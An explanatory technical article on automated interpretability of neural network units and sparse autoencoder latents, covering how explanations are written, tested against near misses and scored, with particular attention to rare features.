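Wrong explanations seem to be common. Han and colleagues measured how reliably text written from Neuronpedia's explanations activated the right unit, and the average score was about 0.30 out of 1 for 120 units in three models. In one of Graham and colleagues' cases, a misleading description led GPT-4o to write the wrong kind of text for a latent that mostly fires on the number "1". A search that returns nothing is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks a feature, especially a rare one that the explainer may never have seen.

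### The case for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, someone studying news headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts clicks.

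The disappointing results for SAEs mostly come from tasks with a known concept. In one evaluation, across 113 tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations. In another, four simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting or fine-tuning was better at making a model write about them. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage in detection.

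Their main positive examples are the traced outputs above and a study of what predicts a measured outcome, such as engagement with headlines. In the study, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, selected the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model explain them. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. An unreliable latent does less harm here because researchers can test the concept it suggests directly on the data.

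Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may consider known concepts more important, and that better methods are making SAEs more competitive on those tasks too. Their positive evidence is also fairly narrow, and one of the paper's lead authors led the main study. A more serious problem for rare features is that checking the data afterwards can expose a false discovery but can't recover a concept for which the SAE had no latent. Surprise, rhyme and addition are all common, so success with them is weak evidence that SAEs can find triggers that appear once in a billion tokens.

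The distinction is still useful in practice. For example, a team could use an SAE to discover that a model reacts to a certain phrase, then train an ordinary classifier on the model's activations to detect it.

### Choosing a method

| Situation | Where to start | What to do next | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known target | Search stored explanations, then write passages about the target and close controls | Construct more inputs for the best few units | The unit represents something broader |
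| Unknown target | Compare datasets or models, and look through the latents that differ most | Construct inputs for units with few or no corpus examples | No unit stands out, or nobody thinks of the trigger |
| Suspected training change | Compare the model before and after training on the same varied text | Train a crosscoder that favours changed directions, and repeat with another seed | The text doesn't contain the trigger |
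| Single strange output | Use attribution on the exact prompt | Reword the prompt, then switch off the top units | Many units each contribute a little |

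## Writing an explanation from the evidence

Once a search has found a unit and some inputs that make it fire, an explainer has to describe what those inputs have in common. It uses only the information in its prompt, so the choice of examples largely determines the explanation.

### What to show the explainer

Many tools show only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, because these tend to have the clearest pattern. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect such examples account for. They switched off the neurons of ResNet-50, an image network, one at a time and recorded the change in its accuracy and loss on 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Some of the rest may be noise,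 because the measure counts every small change, whether it helps or harms. But weaker activations can also have a different meaning. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

The alternative is to sample from across the unit's range of activations, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as typical practice. The prompt then has to show the explainer which examples activate the unit strongly. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a prompt that lists the activations after each example. Choi and colleagues got worse explanations when they put a number after every token than when they marked the tokens with high activations.

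Near misses are passages that resemble the firing examples but don't make the unit fire. They help rule out explanations that are too broad. If a unit fires on ten passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, both "Golden Gate Bridge" and "bridges" fit the evidence. If it doesn't fire on a passage about the Brooklyn Bridge, that rules out "bridges".

The right amount of context depends on the unit. Choi and colleagues used 65-token stretches of web text, while Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* shows 24 tokens around the peak. Short excerpts make it easier to focus on the word where the unit fired, but they can leave out the reason it fired. If a unit responds to a date at the top of a long prompt and fires 500 tokens later, its examples will look unrelated in either format. Excerpts should also continue past the peak, since a neuron like the *Titanic* one may be predicting the next word.

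### The interpretability illusion

Even a very clear pattern can come from the corpus instead of the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied an early Google language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, which they call neurons, though they aren't MLP neurons. Among sentences from the question site Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about what songs mean. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they began with dates, and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had used only one of these corpora would have written a confident explanation that failed on the other two.

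To see how common this was, the researchers labelled groups of ten sentences without knowing which were top-activating and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups from neurons, compared with 14% of the random groups. Across four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions in the vector space had patterns in 82% of their groups, about as many as neurons, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a unit represents anything.

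Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each corpus occupied its own region of the vector space, so a simple classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Similar sentences are also close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per group and another found 1.6.

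Some patterns did hold in all four corpora. For each neuron and each of 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether the token became steadily more frequent or steadily less frequent as the activation rose. This was true of 23–30% of neuron-token pairs within a single corpus, but of only 1.9% in all four. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

### Five examples from legal texts

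This problem is worst for rare features, because a handful of examples will often share something by accident. Suppose passages vary in 1,000 independent traits, such as a formal tone or a mention of money, and each trait is present in 30% of passages. Five random passages would share 2.4 of these traits on average, while 20 passages would almost never share any. But if a trait is present in 95% of the corpus, even 20 passages have a 36% chance of sharing it. In that case, examples from a different kind of text help more than additional examples from the same kind.

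In an invented case, a search finds only five sentences that make a latent fire:

1. The tenant must vacate the premises within thirty days.
2. The defendant has 21 days to file an answer.
3. The appellant must lodge the appeal within six weeks.
4. The buyer may cancel this contract within fourteen days.
5. The employer must respond to the claim within two months.

The latent could represent legal language, deadlines or lengths of time. More sentences with all three traits wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict that the latent will fire on them. The explainer needs sentences that keep two of the traits and remove the third.

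| New sentence | Legal language | Deadline | Length of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the library book within thirty days. | No | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant spent thirty days in prison. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The tenant must vacate the premises by 1 March. | Yes | Yes | No |

If the latent represents legal language, it will fire on the second and third sentences but not on the one about the library book. If it represents deadlines, it will fire on all but the one about prison, and if it represents lengths of time, on all but the one with 1 March. The library sentence is the best one to try first, because the legal setting may only reflect the texts searched.

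The latent may also fire only on a combination of traits. If it fires only on the sentence with 1 March, it probably represents legal deadlines. If it fires on all three, no single trait is necessary, and the explainer has to look for something else the sentences share. Several sentences of each kind would be better than one, in case an odd word affects the result.

### Ranking many candidates

A simple way to improve explanations is to write many and keep the best. Choi and colleagues had a judge score each candidate on held-out passages. One neuron's examples included an English legal notice and sentences in Russian and Italian. Of the five candidates for this neuron, "tokens with specific capitalized letters" scored 0.28, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The other three scored 0.08 or less, so a tool that generated only one explanation would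 probably have produced a poor one.

The full database used 25 machine-generated candidate descriptions for each pole of a neuron. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the winning descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert who saw the same examples. The judge model was trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have raised their scores, but they also scored higher with a judge that lacked that training, by 0.38 to 0.34. However, the machine had many more attempts, since the expert wrote only about three descriptions per neuron.

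The gains from generating more candidate explanations shrink quickly. Choi and colleagues improved the candidates by training the explainer on the highest-scoring earlier ones. They estimate that the original explainer would need 150 candidates to match 50 from the trained one. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the candidates less varied.

The quality of a ranking is limited by the passages used to score the explanations. Choi and colleagues used the 20 strongest held-out passages and five random ones. In the legal case, the strongest passages would probably all be legal deadlines too, so the three explanations could get similar scores on them, but near misses would distinguish the explanations.

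### Allowing several meanings

An explainer that has to give one meaning will either leave out a polysemantic unit's other meanings or write something vague enough to cover them all. Oikarinen and Weng instead explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For an image $x$, the explanation predicts the activation

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the estimated probability that concept $c_i$ is present and $w_i$ is its weight. An explanation of the snow neuron might give snow a large weight and dogs a smaller one.

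One method uses a separate model to estimate which concepts from a long list are present in each image. It then builds an explanation by adding the concepts that best predict the neuron's activation, one at a time, stopping at ten or when another would improve the prediction too little. To test the explanations, the researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well the network still worked. The explanations scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

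The method could easily miss a rare concept, because it adds concepts to reduce the average error over all images. Suppose a concept appears in 5 of 50,000 images and raises the activation by 10 each time, while the neuron's other activations have a standard deviation of 1. Adding the concept would remove only about 1% of the total squared error, so the method might stop before including it. Clustering the strongest examples and explaining each cluster separately would help if those examples include the rare concept.

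### Including effects on the output

An explanation of the neuron that promotes "John" should mention the name, even if the inputs that activate the neuron don't point to it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, obtained this information in two ways. The cheaper one takes the vector $v$ that a unit adds to the residual stream and converts it into a score for every token:

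$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The other method sets the unit to a high activation on 32 random passages and records which token scores change most.

One feature fired on text about business and competition but promoted words about war. Neither fact alone explains the feature well, but together they suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

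Explanations based on a unit's strongest inputs better predicted what activates it, while those based on its outputs better predicted its effect. The gaps reached 15–30 percentage points. For Gemma-2, combining the methods beat the best single method by 6–10 points on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two types of explanation for 100 latents whose explanations had passed both tests. The two explanations were similar for 41% of the latents. For another 46%, the output-based explanation added a second aspect or a more general concept, and for the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation.

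Output information is especially useful for rare units because it requires no examples that make them fire. In one study, researchers took 1,850 Gemma-2 latents that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote inputs based on the tokens each latent promoted or suppressed. These inputs activated 62% of the residual-stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents.

Some of these latents may not represent rare features, because in 73% of the successful cases, a prompt of just the start-of-text marker and one other token was enough. Since some latents fire mainly at the very start of a text, a searcher should also try that token in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

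### Trying to disprove a draft

A good explanation should hold for examples chosen to prove it wrong. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble a latent's firing examples but don't activate it. They also split explanations into separate components and explore a tree of revisions instead of repeatedly editing one draft. They report that both changes improved the explanations, and that the similar but non-activating sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

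In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test whether latents that seem to represent reasoning respond only to words that often accompany it. They insert those words into other text and have a language model write counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a shopping list makes a latent fire, the latent isn't detecting reasoning.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of neurons in image networks on newly generated images. The method groups the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly into clusters, chooses two concepts for each cluster from a fixed list, and has an image generator draw each concept. A concept's activation rate is the share of its generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. One neuron's candidates included "curly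 dense coat", with a rate of 0.98, and "small round beards", with a rate of 0.26.

On ResNet-50, the full method reached an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But Ji and colleagues discarded concepts with below-average rates before calculating the 86%. Without this step the average was 73%, so part of the gain comes from leaving out the weaker concepts. That is reasonable for a tool that can leave some neurons unexplained, provided it reports how many.

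Their selection step could also discard neurons that respond only to rare features. The step keeps a neuron if the neuron's 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times its median. A neuron that fires on one image in 1,000 has only background activity at the 99th percentile, so it could fail this test however strongly it responds to its feature.

### Agents that run experiments

An agent can carry out the whole process, proposing, testing and revising explanations in a loop. MAIA, which Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, did this for image networks. It could combine several tools and choose each experiment based on the results of the last. Tigges and colleagues' agents do similar work on the neurons of a much larger language model.

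Han and colleagues compared SAGE, the agent that narrowed "n't" to "can't", with Neuronpedia's explanations on 40 latents from each of three models. SAGE runs on GPT-5 and can accept more than one explanation for a latent. The table gives averages over four layers. The two "activating text" columns show how reliably text written from an explanation activated the latent. The other two show how well the explanation predicted activations on held-out text.

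| Model | Activating text, Neuronpedia | Activating text, SAGE | Prediction, Neuronpedia | Prediction, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE revises its explanations until text written from them activates the latent, and its large gains are on this same task. Prediction improved much less, and in one layer of Qwen3-4B it didn't improve at all. Text written from a narrow explanation can activate the latent even if the explanation leaves out other inputs that the latent responds to.

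The experiments made some explanations much more precise. Neuronpedia described one Gemma-2-2B latent as responding to multithreading and locks in code. SAGE confirmed this with examples in three programming languages, then tried "He turned the lock on the door" and got no response. The final explanation therefore excludes ordinary uses of the word "lock".

SAGE can still miss a rare trigger unrelated to the corpus examples it starts from. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives its agent a tool that can help by putting candidate tokens from the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. Testing all 128,000 of Llama's tokens this way would mean processing well under a million tokens. This could turn up the rare chemical from the earlier example, but not a trigger that needs several tokens together. The agent also revises three linked explanations of what activates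 the unit, what the unit promotes and how the two are connected.

An agent also needs a rule for when to stop. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies parts of a model that work together on a task. It considers three to five hypotheses in each round and decides when to stop. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando set a default target of 80% accuracy on 24 test cases. An explanation can therefore pass with four wrong answers, and a score of 20 out of 24 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 63% to 95%. An agent that keeps revising until an explanation passes will also pass some bad explanations by luck, so the final explanation needs to be tested on cases the agent hasn't seen.

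### Models that describe activations directly

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) tested one on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Also training it to explain SAE latents gave mixed results. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) trained a model specifically to explain a latent from its decoder direction alone, and the model also worked on latents and SAEs not seen in training. This approach is attractive for rare latents because it doesn't require any text that makes them fire.

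The main danger is that these models invent details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, raised a score for avoiding unsupported claims from 69% to 85%, but their oracle still often made things up. On the secret-word task, asking the same question ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on raised accuracy from 47% for single answers to 94%, but left answers for just 19% of cases. An oracle may also reconstruct the text around an activation and guess from that, without detecting anything the model hasn't written down. For a latent with no known examples, it makes sense to treat the oracle's answer as a suggestion and write passages to test it.

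## Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts activations

An explanation such as "legal deadlines" implies predictions about new text. The unit should fire on a sentence that gives a defendant 21 days to reply, and not on a cake recipe. The main scores differ in what the judge has to predict. They all must use test passages that the explainer has not seen, because it could otherwise score well by copying details from those passages into its explanation.

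### Simulation

In simulation, the judge predicts a number for every token. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Run 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens through the model and rescale the unit's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show the explainer five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and ask for an explanation.
3. Give the judge the explanation and ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random, and ask for the activation of every token.
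4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The tool pools the tokens from all ten fragments and computes a single Pearson correlation. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

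A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. Here is an example with six tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both averages are about 1.67. The top of the fraction comes to 63.3 and the bottom to 65.4, so $r$ is about 0.97. The judge missed one of the two firings, but this barely lowered the score because that firing was weak. If token 6 were the rare chemical from the earlier example, an explanation that left it out would still score very well.

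False alarms affect the score much more, but only if the test includes tokens on which the judge could make them. If we add six tokens on which the unit never fires, and the judge predicts 10 for one of them, the correlation drops to 0.64. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" is too broad, but it gets a high simulation score because the test contains too few other uses of the word.

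### OpenAI's 2023 study

Simulation comes from OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in all. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, OpenAI recorded activations on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens. GPT-4 explained each neuron from the five excerpts that activated it most strongly, and also judged the explanations. The excerpts totaled only about 3.8 million tokens, so the study could provide little evidence about rare features.

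OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total. The vast majority scored poorly. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, reports an average score of 0.147 in layer 10, and lower scores in deeper layers and larger models. That average comes from the easier of two tests, which mixed excerpts that strongly activated the neuron with random ones. Most neurons fired too rarely for random excerpts alone to give a good sample.

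Some scores may be low because the researchers chose neurons as the units to explain. They also started with random directions in layer 10 and alternated between explaining each direction and adjusting it to better fit the explanation's predictions. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. But the procedure optimised the score, so the improvement doesn't show that the directions matter to the model's computation.

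High scores also fell on retesting. Lee and colleagues selected neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's study, explained them again with GPT-4, and scored the new explanations with GPT-3.5. The new scores averaged 0.23, compared with 0.12 for random neurons. The weaker scoring model probably caused part of the drop. Selection may have contributed too, because some of the neurons chosen for their high scores would have scored high partly by chance.

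OpenAI itself cautioned that a neuron may do too many things for a short explanation, or represent something people have no word for. The explanations also left out effects on the output, so two neurons that fire on full stops would get the same explanation even if one helps predict a capital letter and the other counts sentences. Even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation, and could fail on a different kind of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later tested whether neurons fire on all and only the text that their explanations describe. It found high error rates even for the explanations that OpenAI's method rated highest.

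### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that an explanation of an SAE latent should mainly predict whether the latent fires, not how strongly. A typical latent fires on less than 0.01% of passages, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and nonzero values.

In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five short passages in random order, and marks each as firing or non-firing. Paulo and colleagues used 100 firing passages per latent, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-firing ones. The score is balanced accuracy:

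$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing passages flagged}}{\text{all firing passages}}+\frac{\text{non-firing passages left unflagged}}{\text{all non-firing passages}}\right)$$

If the judge flags 80 of the 100 firing passages and 10 of the 100 non-firing ones, the score is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2, or 85%. A judge that flags every passage or none of them gets 50%.

Fuzzing tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In each passage, the marked tokens are either those where the latent fires or random ones.

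The two scores can differ widely. The explanation of one Gemma 2 9B latent described verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. Its fuzzing score was 0.90, because the judge could easily tell whether the marked tokens were such verbs. But these verbs also appear in many passages that don't activate the latent, and the detection score was only 0.43. A latent for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to predict which part of each address would activate it.

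### Cost and agreement

Paulo and colleagues tried two other scores. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and the passages into vectors and checks whether the firing passages are closer to the explanation than the non-firing ones. Surprisal scoring checks whether the explanation makes firing passages easier for a language model to predict. The table compares the main scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. Its prices are for scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for every score except embedding, which uses a much smaller model.

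| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $50 |

The lower price for simulation requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which companies with the best closed models don't provide. At these prices, fuzzing and detection together would cost about $126,000 for ten million latents, while simulation would cost between $360,000 and $1.9 million. Embedding would cost about $5,000, so a team could use it to find the worst explanations before paying for the other methods.

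Fuzzing and simulation ranked 800 explanations similarly, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between detection and simulation was lower, at 0.44. This makes sense because fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right token, whereas detection depends on recognising the right kind of passage. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

A score can also change when nothing about the latent has changed. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly, varying one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means that each latent gets the same score every time, and values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

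| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Average scores did not reflect most of this instability. Mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But the top ten latents by simulation or detection score on one random choice of examples overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who keeps only the best-scoring latents is therefore selecting them partly by which examples happened to be drawn.

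Some changes in score between sources are legitimate, since a latent for code should score badly on Wikipedia. Small samples may also have contributed to the changes. Each source supplied 320,000 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only about 32 times. A rare latent would have far fewer examples, so its score would probably be even less stable.

### Scoring without an explanation

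A low score doesn't show whether the explanation is bad or the unit has no clear meaning. To separate these possibilities, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the explanation. In its intruder test, the judge sees five passages with marked tokens. Four activate the latent about equally strongly, and one doesn't activate it at all. The judge has to find the odd one out, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

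The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65%. They scored over 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. Another version used much less compute by comparing the passages' vectors instead of using a language model, but its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48.

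If a latent does well on the intruder test but its explanation gets a low detection score, the explainer probably missed a pattern. If both scores are low, trying more explanations is less likely to help. The intruder test needs only a few firing passages, so it suits rare latents, but a high score can come from an accidental pattern. In the earlier example of five legal sentences, the judge could easily pick out a cake recipe without knowing whether the latent represents legal language, deadlines or lengths of time.

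Anthropic developed two harder tests in August 2024. In the first, Claude writes two nearly identical sentences, only one of which involves a given concept. The judge sees examples that activate a latent and predicts which of the two sentences activates it. Anthropic wanted this test because latents often activated on one sentence but not on another that seemed to fit equally well. A "flower" latent, for instance, might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In the second test, the judge sees examples from two latents and decides which latent a new passage belongs to.

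### What rarity does to a score

Rare latents often have too few examples to score. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,000 latents. On average, 30% of the latents in a layer fired 200 times or fewer, and 15% never fired. Their procedure uses 40 firing passages to write an explanation and another 100 to score it. Collecting 140 passages for a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would take about 1.4 billion tokens.

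A score based on fewer passages is much less precise. If a judge correctly flags nine out of ten firing passages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

Even with plenty of examples, balanced accuracy says little about how an explanation would perform on natural text. Suppose a feature fires in one passage in 100,000. A judge using its explanation flags 95% of the firing passages and 5% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 95%. These are the results for ten million natural passages:

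| | Feature fires | Feature doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the judge | 95 | 499,995 |

The judge flags 500,090 passages, of which only 95 activate the feature. That is about 0.02%, or one in 5,300. In general, if the feature fires in a fraction $p$ of passages, and the judge flags a fraction $t$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the rest, the share of flagged passages that are correct is

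$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that, for rare events in general, precision drops sharply as $p$ falls unless the false-alarm rate also falls. In this example, the judge could flag only about one in 105,000 non-firing passages if half of the flagged passages are to be correct.

A precise explanation might achieve that. If it names the coffee shop, a competent judge should flag hardly any random passages. But the usual test couldn't confirm this, because if the judge makes no false alarms on 100 non-firing passages, we can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 105,000 would take about 315,000 passages without a false alarm. At Paulo and colleagues' price for detection, that would cost about $19 for one latent, or $190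 million for ten million latents.

### Random passages and near misses

Random non-firing passages are also too easy a test. Suppose a unit fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge, but its explanation is "bridges", and other bridges appear in one passage in 1,000. A sample of 100 random non-firing passages has about a 90% chance of containing no other bridges. If it contains none, the broad explanation will score as well as the correct one.

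Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages rarely contain the token that activates a latent, so they can't show whether the latent responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts. Papers such as *DECODE* (2026) still use random passages.

A better test includes near misses. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses 20 passages that activate a feature above its threshold, ten on which its activation is zero, and ten near misses on which its activation peaks below the threshold. If all ten near misses mentioned other bridges, a perfect judge using the explanation "bridges" would wrongly flag half of the 20 passages below the threshold. Its balanced accuracy would be 75%, compared with 100% without the near misses. The explanation "Golden Gate Bridge" would still score 100%.

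A passage just below the threshold may contain the right concept, though, and so count against a good explanation, especially if the threshold is arbitrary. Other near misses can come from passages that activate a similar latent but not the one under test. Paulo and colleagues note earlier findings that many explanations can't distinguish between similar latents. For a rare unit, the most practical option may be to have a language model write near misses, such as reviews of other coffee shops on the same street, then check that the unit doesn't fire on them.

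Near misses matter because many latents can share an explanation. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that detection can't show whether an explanation identifies one latent or describes a group. The explanation "San Francisco" could score well for each of the eleven San Francisco latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary without distinguishing any of them from the others. A tool that keeps the highest-scoring explanation may favour such general descriptions.

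The non-firing passages should also match the firing ones in length, formatting and number of marked tokens, because *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows that shortcuts in the test data can produce good scores even when the explanation isn't used.

### Firing only on the concept, and firing on all of it

An explanation should be neither too narrow nor too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on pets. Among the test images, it fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

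| Explanation | Firing images that fit the explanation | Fitting images that make the neuron fire |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

The middle column shows whether the neuron fires only on what the explanation describes, and the last column shows whether it fires on everything the explanation describes. Top-activating examples give information only about the middle column, where "animal" does as well as "pet".

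Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of combining such results. They checked whether each score fell when they randomly removed half of a concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, or added extra labels, making it too broad. Only five passed both checks, including Pearson correlation and F1, which is high only when both percentages in a given row are high. Those that failed included tests that mix top-activating inputs with random ones.

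When a feature is rare, an overly broad explanation can still have high balanced accuracy. Suppose a unit fires on 10 of 100,000 passages, and its explanation fits those ten and ten others. The explanation's balanced accuracy is 99.995%, but its F1 is 0.67 because half of the passages it fits don't activate the unit. Calculating F1 for natural text requires the feature's real frequency, because a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages makes precision look much too high.

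Few passages in a corpus fit the explanation of a rare unit, so it is hard to check whether the unit fires on everything it should. A language model can write more such passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, did this without using explanations. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. They defined a latent's sensitivity as the share of the new passages on which it fires.

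They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages that fitted their explanations, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Some of this could be chance, because each latent was tested on only ten passages. A latent that fires on five of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

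The new passages seem to have been good. Annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did, and rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable". They gave the same rating to 83% of the genuine activating passages mixed in as a check.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents, but between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. This drop is a drawback because larger dictionaries are better at finding rare features. Absorption is a likely reason for the drop.

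None of these results applies directly to rare features. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 firing passages in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These rules removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) did test less common latents, checking whether they still fired when a text was paraphrased. They fired on 69% of paraphrases, and a change to the SAE raised this to 75.5%. But they also fired on 45% of paraphrases of a different text, and the same change raised that to 51%, so most of the gain came from firing more often in general. Latents that fire on about half of unrelated texts are also far more common than a latent for a coffee shop would be.

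Tian and colleagues' method tests the latent, because the new passages are based on the latent's examples. To test the explanation as well, a tool can have a language model write a second set of passages from the explanation alone, as Han and colleagues did for SAGE. If the latent fires on the first set but not the second, the problem is probably the explanation. If it fires on neither, the latent may be insensitive. For a rare latent, the language model should also vary whatever the few known examples have in common, as with the legal sentences.

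### Scores to report together

| Question | What to report |
|---|---|
| Does the explanation fit the text that activates the unit? | Share of held-out firing passages flagged, separately for strong and weak activations |
| Does it exclude other text? | Share of random passages flagged and, separately, share of near misses flagged |
| Does the unit fire whenever the explanation fits? | Share of newly written passages that activate it |
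| Does the explanation identify the right tokens? | Fuzzing score, or simulation score if the strength of the activation matters |
| Do the firing passages have a clear pattern? | Intruder score |

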